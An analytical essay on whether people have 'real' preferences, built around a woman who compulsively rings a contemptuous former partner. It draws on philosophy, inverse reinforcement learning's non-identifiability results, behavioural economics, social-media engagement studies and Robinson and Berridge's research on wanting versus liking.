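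He says both arguments assume that a person has a utility function with a single term for death that guides every decision. He thinks people instead have a set of behaviours that different situations trigger. A fire makes them run, but the thought of old age doesn't make them buy cryonics. They then guess their own attitude to death from what they do. "I don't think there are true preferences," he writes, though he would still use the term for tendencies that a person keeps on reflection.

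The two choices can be consistent. Suppose a woman would escape a fire to raise her chance of survival from 10% to 100%, even if it meant suffering burns she would otherwise pay $90,000 to avoid. Going on living is worth at least $100,000 to her. If she won't pay $50,000 for cryonics because she gives it a 1% chance of working, we can infer only that living is worth less than $5 million to her. Her choices would conflict if she thought cryonics had at least a 50% chance. Alexander's argument therefore works best for people who would turn down even reliable cryonics because they think death in old age is natural.

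A reader of the post suggested instead that a person may want to live, to fit in with others and to put off paperwork. Only the first wish matters in a fire, but the other two count against signing up for cryonics and may together outweigh the wish to live. This would explain the behaviour without giving up the idea that people have stable wants, as Alexander's later model of the drinker does.

### A mind with two sets of goals

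When a person's words and actions conflict, the reason may be that different parts of the mind produce them. *Hypocrisy*, by the psychologist Robert Kurzban, argues that the brain consists of specialised systems, some of which work against each other. Kurzban therefore thinks it is misguided to look for a single self behind everything a person says and does.

In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), Alexander compared two theories about a drinker who says he wants to stop. On the "Naive" theory, he really wants to stop, but his unconscious mind hijacks his actions. On the "Cynic's" theory, he really wants to drink, but his conscious mind hijacks his thoughts and makes him believe otherwise. Alexander noticed that both theories describe the same events, with the conscious mind controlling what the man says and the unconscious mind controlling what he does. They differ only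 over which preference to call "real" and sympathise with.

This is a strong argument for the fifth view, at least if the drinker is sincere. If he is lying to his wife, the theories do describe different events, because he knows he would rather drink.

The computer engineer Wei Dai built a more detailed model in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), as a test for anyone who proposes to extract a well-defined set of preferences from a human being. The "master" agent stands for the unconscious parts of the mind and values health, sex, status and power. The "slave" agent stands for the conscious parts, and it alone decides what the person says and does. The slave seeks pleasure, avoids pain, and pursues whatever other goals the master has given it. The master can reward or punish the slave and can rewrite its goals without the slave knowing.

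For example, the master might make the slave obsessed with number theory to gain status. If circumstances change, the slave may suddenly feel that mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics. In both cases, it honestly says that it loves the subject for its own sake. The model may also explain why someone might sincerely seek power to help people, then lose interest in helping them once they have it.

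Dai saw three ways to say what such a person wants:

- We could treat the two agents as one person. The master's values then look like the real ones, and the love of number theory is only a means to status.
- We could count only the slave's values, perhaps because only the slave is conscious. But those values change, so the answer would depend on when we asked.
- We could look for a compromise between the two, as if they were separate people.

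One reader doubted that the second option's dependence on timing matters, since people who fall in love partly by chance don't want their partners any less. The same reader thought the master looks more like evolution than like a part of anyone's mind, and that if it could switch off pain whenever that helped, torture wouldn't hurt. Another reader questioned the model because far more people and talent go into mathematics than the status it brings could explain.

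Dai's model also leaves out weakness of will, so it doesn't describe the telephone case very well. In the model, the slave controls the person's actions and would leave the phone alone if it wanted to. The model comes closer to what the friend means by "secretly", since it includes a hidden aim that the person sincerely denies. But it doesn't determine whose aim that is, and an observer who discovered the master would still have to choose between Dai's three answers.

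### Whether to bargain with an urge

The economist Robin Hanson favours compromise between the conflicting parts of a person, as he does in conflicts generally, because "every side can expect to get more of what it wants" from a deal than from all-out conflict (quoted in Caplan, Econlib, 2009). He objected to Alexander's 2009 post, which had sided with the conscious mind because it can be rational, moral and aware. Hanson asked why unconscious minds couldn't be those things too, and why those were the features that mattered. He said that calling conscious goals the person's own assumes the answer.

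Caplan doubts the general principle, because some people are better at fighting than at bargaining, and one willing fighter is enough to start a conflict. This could also apply within a person. If the caller's urge wins nearly every night, a compromise gives it less than it gets now.

In 2011, Alexander gave a different reason for refusing to compromise. He argued that negotiation makes sense only with something that can understand a deal and keep to it. We could offer tornadoes empty villages to destroy if they left the towns alone, but they wouldn't keep to the agreement. In his view the unconscious mind wouldn't either, because it just goes on seeking reward and avoiding punishment. He compares urges to wildfires. Foresters let some small fires burn because total suppression leads to bigger ones, not out of fairness to the fire.

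He added that urges aren't preferences at all. A dieter may feel tempted by a cookie in front of him, but he would have no urge to press a button that sent one from a shop to his stomach, and he would happily press a button that removed the temptation. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and refuse to press one that removed the ambition.

A reader pointed out that people who want heroin invent new ways to get it, rather than only responding to whatever is in front of them. Alexander conceded that his model was too simple. The caller's urge is similar, because she finds the man's new number when he changes it. So we can't dismiss her wish to ring as a reflex, although she might still press the button that removed it.

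Alexander's point about bargaining seems right, but it doesn't answer Hanson's worry about fairness. A baby can't keep a deal either, and we still take account of what it wants. To ignore an urge altogether, we need a reason to think that the person loses nothing when it goes unsatisfied. The two might still give the caller the same advice. Hanson could recommend one short call every Wednesday as a fair settlement, and Alexander could recommend the same call as a controlled burn if it made Sunday easier. If the calls did nothing to weaken the urge, Alexander would have no reason to continue them, but Hanson might still think that this side of her was owed something.

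### Building a ranking

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, thinks we have to construct a person's utility function because there isn't one to discover. He wants a goal that an AI system could safely pursue on someone's behalf, and he prefers utility functions because they are stable and carry over to new situations. He and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't settle what a person prefers, so he starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes in thought along one dimension, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor or to avoid an alley for fear of muggers. Armstrong says we choose to count these as preferences, and nothing in the universe requires us to.

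A person has many partial preferences, and they conflict. Armstrong's method gives each a weight for how strongly the person holds it and then adds them up. People also have preferences about their preferences, and these raise or lower the weights. In a simplified version, a desire's final strength is

max(0, w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …)

where each w is the weight of one of the person's attitudes, and each e, between −1 and 1, is how far that attitude supports or rejects the desire. Suppose the caller's liking for the idea of ringing has a weight of 60 and supports the desire fully. Her wish to be rid of the desire rejects it fully. If that wish has a weight of 40, the desire to ring keeps a strength of 20. If it has a weight of 80, the sum is −20, and the desire counts for nothing.

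The formula stops at zero because rejecting a desire is not the same as wanting the opposite. Someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" has no desire to be slim, but she doesn't want to be fat either. Similarly, the caller's wish to lose the urge doesn't by itself show that she wants never to hear from the man again, which would be a separate preference with its own weight. Armstrong is less sure that rejected desires should drop to zero when they are part of someone's identity, as the desire to be a loyal friend can be.

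He also expects people to form opinions when asked for them. Someone who has never thought about liposuction might oppose it if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by" and favour it if it begins "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong would average the views the person might reach without undue influence. Some people would still reject any answer because they don't like being told what they want.

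Dai objected that many people have terrible preferences about their preferences. The man whose church condemns his attraction to men might give so much weight to his wish to be straight that the formula would erase the attraction. Armstrong answered that in such cases he would give more weight to ordinary preferences. That may well be the right choice for this man, but the method's designer is then deciding when to trust people's judgements about themselves. Armstrong accepts that many of his choices are somewhat arbitrary. He is looking for an adequate result, and hopes that different versions would all avoid disasters because each would include people's strongest wishes, such as not wanting everyone to die.

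### Wants that survive the asking

The evidence that preferences are unsettled comes mainly from choices between options of similar value. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, for example, had almost the same average payoff. If the safer bet had offered $400 instead of $4, nearly everyone would have both chosen it and priced it higher. A person can lack a settled ranking of two similar bets and still have settled preferences between options that differ greatly.

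People can also work out a preference on the spot without making it up. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* cites an argument by John Pollock that a brain couldn't store a separate preference for every pair of possible situations, because there would be more of them than there are particles in the universe. Three hundred yes-or-no features are enough to describe about 2 × 10⁹⁰ situations. Pollock estimates that about 600 basic facts about a person's desires could generate all these preferences. If so, a person can have a definite preference between two things she has never compared, just as the product of two numbers is definite before she multiplies them. The students' reversals show that how people work out a preference sometimes depends on the question, but not that it always does.

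Some apparent conflicts come only from the word "prefer", which Fanciullo thinks has the same two senses as "want". His example is Jill, who promised her husband she would stay sober and so drinks water with dinner. She prefers wine in the attraction sense and water in the behavioural sense, and she isn't confused or divided.

Readers of *Secrets of the eliminati* also objected that a preference could be real without having its own place in the brain, just as a red pixel in a compressed image is real although no single bit in the file encodes it. One reader said that he predicts other people by assuming they have preferences, and that this usually works. He would drop the assumption if someone showed him a model that predicted better.

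Even if there is no single true preference, some ways of settling a conflict are better than others. Asking the caller a leading question is worse than asking her a neutral one, and asking her once is worse than asking in different words on different days. Letting her former partner decide what she wants by wearing her down would be worse still. We can know that some methods are better without knowing of a hidden ranking that they match.

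So the friend should ask in several ways, and may find that some of the caller's answers never change. Whether the caller wants to ring may depend on the hour and the wording. But suppose the caller would always rather he were kind than contemptuous, at ten at night and at breakfast, whether she is choosing, predicting how she would feel or advising someone else. Then the friend has good reason to drop the idea that the caller secretly wants his contempt for its own sake.

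## Whether behaviour alone can decide between the views

Suppose the caller's friend stopped asking questions and only watched. There is a proof that even if she watched for years and saw what the caller does on every kind of evening, including the ones when he is kind and the ones when the phone is broken, she couldn't work out what the caller wants unless she also assumed something about how those wants lead to the caller's actions.

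### Three explanations that fit everything she does

Computer scientists call the task of working out goals from actions inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the problem into three parts. A *policy*, π, is a complete list of what a person would do in every situation. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her reasoning, habits and lapses. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy:

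p(R) = π

The observer sees only the person's policy π, and has to infer both the reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and the planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. This is a bit like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so observing more behaviour wouldn't help.

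At ten at night the caller rings. Here are three explanations:

- She has a *rational* planner, which always picks the action with the highest reward. Ringing scores 1 and everything else scores 0.
- She has an *anti-rational* planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward. Ringing scores −1 and everything else scores 0.
- She has an *indifferent* planner, which makes her ring whatever she wants. Every action scores 0.

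We can do the same for every other situation. On Sunday afternoon, for example, handing over the phone scores 1, −1 or 0, depending on the explanation. All three explanations then predict everything she will do. On the first she wants to do everything she does, on the second she hates everything she does, and on the third she wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can pair any reward function with some planner that yields the policy a person actually follows. The friend's theory that the caller wants contempt and the theory that she wants only to be rid of him both fit her behaviour.

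Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. If an explanation fits, applying its planner to its reward produces the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of the three bad explanations adds only a few lines to the policy, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.

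A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must describe the person's biases in detail, such as how fast the caller's pull builds and how much it sways her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward in any sensible explanation gives another explanation of about the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a good account of what the caller wants from its exact opposite. These results assume that length is measured in a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer happened to be very short.

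Nobody believes the bad explanations, because we assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*. Since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, they must share some of these assumptions.

The views about what the caller really wants also rest on different assumptions about her planner. The view that her actions show what she wants assumes that her planner is rational at all hours, while the view that she really wants what she endorses assumes that it is unreliable at ten at night. Both views are compatible with the same record of her behaviour, so the record alone can't show which view is right.

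Looking inside a person might help show what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is even better. Either want would lead to the same act. If we could see that she was working out the odds from the cards, we would conclude she wanted the money. In practice we would watch her on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret people that way.

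### What stays hidden if she is rational

Assuming that the caller is rational would rule out the anti-rational and indifferent planners, but wouldn't reveal everything she wants. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey attempts in economics and machine learning to infer preferences from behaviour. They find that in both fields, many reward functions explain the same choices. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no choices, just as the unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary.

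A more serious ambiguity concerns when the reward arrives. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem on this, which it credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). Suppose we attach any number we like, Φ, to each situation, and change the rewards as follows:

new reward = old reward + Φ(this situation) − β × expected Φ(next situation)

Here β is the weight a person gives to the next period compared with this one. The changes cancel out over time, so a rational person behaves exactly as before.

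Suppose the caller gives tomorrow 90% of the weight of today, and let Φ be −4 for the morning after a call and 0 for everything else. The call becomes 3.6 better (0.9 × 4) and the morning after becomes 4 worse. At night she discounts that 4 to 3.6, so the two changes cancel. A woman who enjoys the calls and has terrible mornings could therefore act exactly like a woman who gets little from the calls and has mild mornings. The difference between these women matters to people who think that real wanting is attraction.

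*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all such ambiguity will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Even so, inferred preferences can be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that Google trained on 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers like. It improved the quality of Google's recommended routes by 16–24%. Most drivers want to get somewhere without much trouble and choose accordingly, so assuming that they are roughly rational does little harm, though it would do more in the telephone case.

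### Assuming particular mistakes

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard assumptions about how wants lead to behaviour are wrong in most applications. The paper describes improving them either by adding known human biases by hand or by learning the biases from data.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, took the first approach. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose what they prefer, with random slips. On that assumption, if the caller rings on five evenings out of seven, she prefers to ring and her two quiet evenings were slips. Evans and colleagues instead allowed for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110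 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she goes into the shop. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The researchers then imagined one person who made three trips, ending up with doughnuts on two and reaching the café by the long detour on the other. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, because the detour makes little sense for someone who prefers doughnuts. The caller who hands over her phone on Sundays provides the same kind of evidence.

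Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% also thought that the person preferred the café. This shows that people don't just count choices, but the margin is too small to conclude that most people would agree with the model. What people already knew also affected their explanations. A group of 120 people who had been told that the person knew the area, and had been shown her earlier trips to the café, rated temptation as the best explanation of a visit to the doughnut shop. In another experiment, people without this background more often explained her route by her tastes, or by a mistake about which shops were open.

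The model can reach the café conclusion only because it treats what a person would want without discounting as her preference. This gives priority to what she wants when planning the trip over what she wants when standing outside the shop. That may well be right, but Evans and colleagues built it into the model rather than inferring it from the trips.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* why assuming the wrong bias is dangerous. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. He underestimated how long the work would take. An observer who assumed he overvalued immediate rewards might conclude that he enjoys writing all night, and a helpful AI system acting on that conclusion might delete his draft so he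 could write it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated agents with various biases moving around small maps towards rewards, and trained a neural network to recover both the biases and the rewards. They judged each method by how much reward someone would collect by pursuing the goals it had inferred. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, they had to assume that an agent plans the same way on similar maps, and also either that its goals were known on some of the maps or that it was fairly good at getting what it wanted.

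When some goals were known, acting on the inferred goals earned an average of 89.5% of the possible reward, compared with 67% when the agent was assumed to be perfectly rational and 79.7% when it was assumed to make random slips. However, the neural network planned imprecisely. When the agent really was rational, using the learned model of planning earned about 87%, compared with 98.1% for an exact model of rational planning.

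The results were much worse with neither known goals nor the assumption of competence. For rational agents, one such version predicted 72% of moves on new maps, more than any other method, but pursuing the goals it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. With the assumption of competence, the same method predicted 64% of moves and the goals it inferred earned 88.5%. So the method that best predicted the agents' moves was among the worst at identifying their goals. The friend could likewise become very good at predicting the caller's evenings without understanding her wishes.

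The friend could use a version of the known-goals approach by noticing how the caller behaves when what she wants is clear, such as getting to work on time or looking after her mother. If the caller often gives in to immediate temptations and regrets it, the calls may be the same kind of lapse. But Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so someone who reliably gets to work on time may still act against her own wishes with one man.

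Irrational behaviour can sometimes reveal more about preferences than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whichever of the two rewards near it is larger, so its route doesn't reveal which it prefers. An over-optimistic agent reveals its preference by risking the hole to reach the larger reward. Similarly, a realistic woman might never ring this man, however much she wanted him to be kind. If the caller is over-optimistic and rings mostly on her birthday, or after he has sent a friendly message, the timing shows that she is hoping for kindness.

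### When economists distrust choices

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that people's choices display from *normative* preferences, which represent their actual interests. They list five conditions that make the two more likely to differ:

- *Passive choice.* At four companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months if they had to sign up. If the company enrolled them unless they objected, between 86% and 96% were in it.
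- *Complexity.* Each ten extra funds on a savings plan's menu go with a fall of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the share of employees who join.
- *Limited personal experience.* New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years.
- *Marketing by third parties.* Funds that track the same share index charge very different fees, and people pay the higher ones partly because of advertising.
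- *Choices over time.* People often plan to accept a cost now for a later benefit, then change their minds when the cost is due.

They illustrate the last condition with an action that has a cost of 4 and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. Suppose a person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. While both the cost and the benefit are in the future, the action is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her, so she plans to do it. When the time comes, the cost counts in full and the action is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she doesn't do it. For the caller, the cost might be sitting through the evening and the benefit a better Monday, which would explain why her preference on Sunday afternoon has reversed by ten o'clock.

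The other conditions mostly don't apply to her. She dials actively, the choice is simple, and she has had months of experience. If he sends her messages saying he misses her, they may act something like marketing.

Beshears and colleagues also suggest six ways to find out what is in people's interests. Economists can fit a model that includes people's mistakes, require people to make an active choice, look at the choices of experienced people, average many people's choices, ask people what they want, or consult relevant experts. Two of these methods conflict in the telephone case, where the caller is experienced and still rings but says she wants to stop.

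They think that what people say deserves some weight. In American surveys, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year before starting again. But they think governments should not intervene when the measures conflict, and should only advise even when the measures agree. That rule is sensible for governments because they can easily become overbearing. The caller's friend has less reason to hold back, since the caller asked for her help.

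### What online platforms learn from use

Online platforms infer what people want from their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it, thinking that the guest obviously likes crisps, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

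In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The thoughtful side gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and being on the platform costs it W per post in time it could spend elsewhere. After each post, it still wants more with probability q. But with probability p, a post hooks the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The expected length of a session, in posts, is

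1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term is how many posts the user wants and the second is how many extra she reads. The session's expected worth to her thoughtful side is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this is negative, she doesn't open the app at all. These are the results when v is 3 and W is 1:

| Posts she wants | Extra posts she reads | Session length | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
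| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 0, because she quits | 0 |

The platform sees only the session length, so it can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making its posts harder to stop reading, the user spends more time there but gets less and less out of it, until she suddenly leaves. Someone counting the caller's calls might be just as surprised if she rang more and more often and then never again.

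Kleinberg and colleagues also make a normative choice in this model by treating the thoughtful side's preferences as the user's actual ones. They suggest that platforms survey users to find out whether longer sessions leave them more or less satisfied, or how much of their time on the platform they didn't want to spend.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran a survey of this kind in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. Twitter's algorithm predicted what people would engage with. For each participant, the researchers collected the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown first and the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

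Participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly higher than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also picked angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. Yet Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So time spent was a poor guide to what these users said they wanted, at least for politics.

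A study by Milli and colleagues suggests that people's considered answers about what they want can include prejudices as well as better judgement. Re-ranking the roughly twenty tweets by each person's answers made the list less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. The new list had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. The study covers a single moment and a small pool of tweets, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

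### Tests for the telephone case

The friend can still learn a lot from the caller's behaviour if she makes some reasonable assumptions. Four explanations are worth comparing. The caller may secretly want contempt. She may have an urge to ring that has nothing to do with wanting contempt. She may hope, wrongly, that this time he will be kind. Or she may be afraid of what will happen if she doesn't ring, such as his turning up angry at her door. The table shows which explanations each observation supports:

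| Observation | Secret wish | Urge | Mistaken hope | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She calls less when calling takes a little effort | Weakly against | For | Weakly against | Against |
| She blocks his number when calm | Against | For | Against | Against |
| She feels relief after a contemptuous call | Unclear | For | Against | For |
| She feels pleasure after a contemptuous call | For | Unclear | Against | Against |
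| She feels nothing after a contemptuous call | Against | For | Against | Weakly against |
| She pursues the same treatment from others | For | Against | Unclear | Weakly against |
| She still denies the wish when candour is safe | Against, if she would know of it | Weakly for | Weakly for | Weakly for |

The first test is useful only if the effort is small, because a strong enough deterrent, like the one in the gun-to-the-head test, would stop almost anyone. If leaving the phone upstairs stops her, she probably isn't ringing out of fear, since a frightened person would climb the stairs.

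Relief is hard to interpret. It could come from the end of a craving, from learning that he isn't angry enough to come round, or from a feeling that she has now been punished as she deserves. Pleasure is clearer, if the friend checks what pleased her. If she is happy only after calls in which he is kind, that supports hope as the explanation.

The best evidence for a secret wish would be that she sought the same treatment elsewhere, particularly if she lost interest in people once they were nice to her. Ending up with several unkind partners would be much weaker evidence, because unkind people are often charming at first. Her denial is evidence against a wish that she is hiding, but it is little evidence against one that she hasn't noticed.

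The friend can combine these observations, but the result depends on her assumptions. Suppose she starts by thinking a secret wish and an urge equally likely. She thinks a woman with only an urge is five times as likely to block his number as a woman who wants contempt, and three times as likely to feel nothing after a call. If the caller does both, and we treat the two observations as independent, the odds are 15 to 1 in favour of the urge. But if the friend decides that a woman who wanted contempt would be just as likely to block him, to make him crueller next time, then blocking no longer favours either explanation and the odds fall to 3 to 1. If she explains away the lack of feeling too, the odds return to even.

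More observations of the same kind won't remove this dependence. For Armstrong and Mindermann, the caller's words, tears and sighs of relief are also part of her policy. They are evidence of what she wants only if we assume that she usually tells the truth and that people tend to feel pleased when they get what they want. Those are good assumptions about most people, and the friend should keep them, but has to make them before interpreting the evidence. The explanations can also be true together, since the caller may have an urge that is stronger on nights when she is hopeful.

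Even if every test pointed to an urge, the friend would know why the caller rings but not whether she really wants to ring. People who judge what someone really wants by her actions, by what attracts her, or by what she endorses could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about that.

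## Urges that people neither enjoy nor endorse

The caller's friend treats an urge to ring and a secret wish for contempt as competing explanations for the calls. That makes sense only if a person can feel pulled towards something without liking or approving of it. In their theory of addiction, Robinson and Berridge propose that drugs can strengthen an urge without adding to the pleasure. They base this on evidence that urges and pleasure depend on different processes in the brain.

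### Rats that like sugar but won't fetch it

Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats make similar faces, so researchers can estimate how much a rat likes a taste without relying on its choices. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. If so, rats without dopamine should stop enjoying sugar.

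Drugs that block dopamine did not change rats' reactions to sweetness. In another experiment, researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in brain areas involved in reward. The rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord, but they made the usual pleased faces when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, so the faces weren't fixed reflexes. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats keener to get food without making them like it more.

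Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces what they call *incentive salience*, which makes a reward, or a cue for it, attract an animal's attention and draw the animal towards it. They also call it "wanting", in quotation marks. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes an explanation that the marks are there because incentive salience differs from everyday wanting and need not involve a conscious goal.

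Rats cannot report pleasure, so researchers assume that certain facial expressions show it. Evidence from people supports this assumption. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rate the pleasantness of sugar and milkshakes normally, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

### The salt lever

Rats can feel a pull towards a cue for something they have only ever found disgusting. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed this with 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (Mike Robinson is not the Terry Robinson who developed the addiction theory with Berridge.) Each rat had a tube that delivered liquid straight into its mouth. Whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall, the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After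 at least 50 rounds, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they were short of salt, a state they had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They showed no extra interest in the other two levers. Some days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its appeal.

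In the model the researchers use to explain this, the pull of a cue at the moment it appears is

pull = learned value + log κ + γ × value of what comes next

Here γ discounts later events, and κ represents the current state of the brain and body. When the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2, and ignore the last term. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3 and the pull becomes about +1, even though the rat has had no new experience of the salt.

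If people work in a similar way, the caller's memories of the calls don't fully determine how strongly she feels drawn to them. Robinson and Berridge think that stress and strong emotion can also intensify an urge. She could remember last night's call clearly and still feel a stronger urge tonight because she had a bad day at work.

The salt experiment doesn't show that the rats wanted something they disliked. When the researchers gave them salt water later that day, the rats made mostly pleased faces, and most had already made such faces at the lever. Their urge conflicted with how the salt had tasted in the past, but not with how it would taste now.

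Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) came closer to completely separating wanting from pleasure in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They stimulated part of the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it electric shocks. The rats kept returning to the rod, although Robinson and Berridge say that this stimulation doesn't make things more pleasant. The experiment shows that an animal can be drawn to something it gets no pleasure from, but not how often this happens naturally, because the pull depended on artificial stimulation.

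### Pills, drink and unreliable rewards

Some of the best human evidence comes from medicines for Parkinson's disease. Patients who take no medicine are less likely than other people to develop addictions. Some modern medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients crave L-Dopa, a medicine that raises dopamine, and may visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. They don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. In one study, these patients reported wanting L-Dopa more compulsively when it released more dopamine in their brains, but they didn't report liking it more.

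Scott Alexander imagined a machine that gives a man an urge to slap himself, and a patient who starts gambling after a change of medicine is in a similar position. The pills plausibly strengthened an interest in gambling that he already had, since many patients develop no such urges and those who do develop different ones, but it would be far-fetched to say they revealed a secret wish to lose his savings. Even if they did strengthen an existing interest, the strength of his urge would be poor evidence of how much he had wanted to gamble before.

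In addiction, wanting and liking usually separate only partly. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol problem wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. Robinson and Berridge suggest that in a few extreme cases people may want a drug they don't like at all. If the caller's urge worked like an addiction, she would be unusual in getting no pleasure from the calls.

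She might also be drawn to the calls because the man is occasionally kind. Rats become more attracted to a cue if food follows it half the time than if food always follows it. Alexander, writing on LessWrong as Yvain, describes a beginner golfer who spends most of each round annoyed with himself but keeps playing because he occasionally plays a hole well. He thinks ordinary learning from rewards can explain why people want things they don't enjoy, though he notes that researchers in the field disagree. The salt lever is a problem for his explanation because it had never brought the rats anything good. But learning may be enough to explain her urge if some of the calls have been kind.

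Urges also depend on opportunity. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until shortly before landing, when they will soon be able to smoke. If the caller's urge is similar, giving her phone to the friend on Sunday may weaken the urge as well as prevent the call. The friend could check this by asking her on Monday how strong the urge was.

### Objections to the theory

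Most objections Robinson and Berridge discuss concern their account of addiction rather than the difference between wanting and liking. Some researchers think people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that people also relapse months after withdrawal ends, and that cocaine is addictive although it causes only weak withdrawal.

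Others explain addiction as habit. Robinson and Berridge reply that habit alone can't supply the ingenuity people often need to find money for drugs and someone to sell them. Another critic objected that drug users often like their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree, and take some of the blame for the misunderstanding because a diagram in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. Their theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking.

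The role of dopamine in opioid addiction is more disputed. Some researchers argue that people can use drugs such as heroin without relying on the dopamine systems that incentive-sensitization theory describes. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge maintain that the theory does cover opioids but acknowledge that this is controversial.

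Some theorists say that taking drugs is always a choice, because even addicted people respond to rewards and threats. Robinson and Berridge answer, much as Sripada does, that a person can resist an urge many times and still give in eventually. They add that such a compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it." That seems a good description, but Caplan could accept much of it and still say that the urge is simply a strong preference. The evidence shows that how strongly a person is drawn to something can differ from how much they enjoy it, but we need a further argument to show that being drawn to it isn't a preference.

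### Whether incentive salience is wanting

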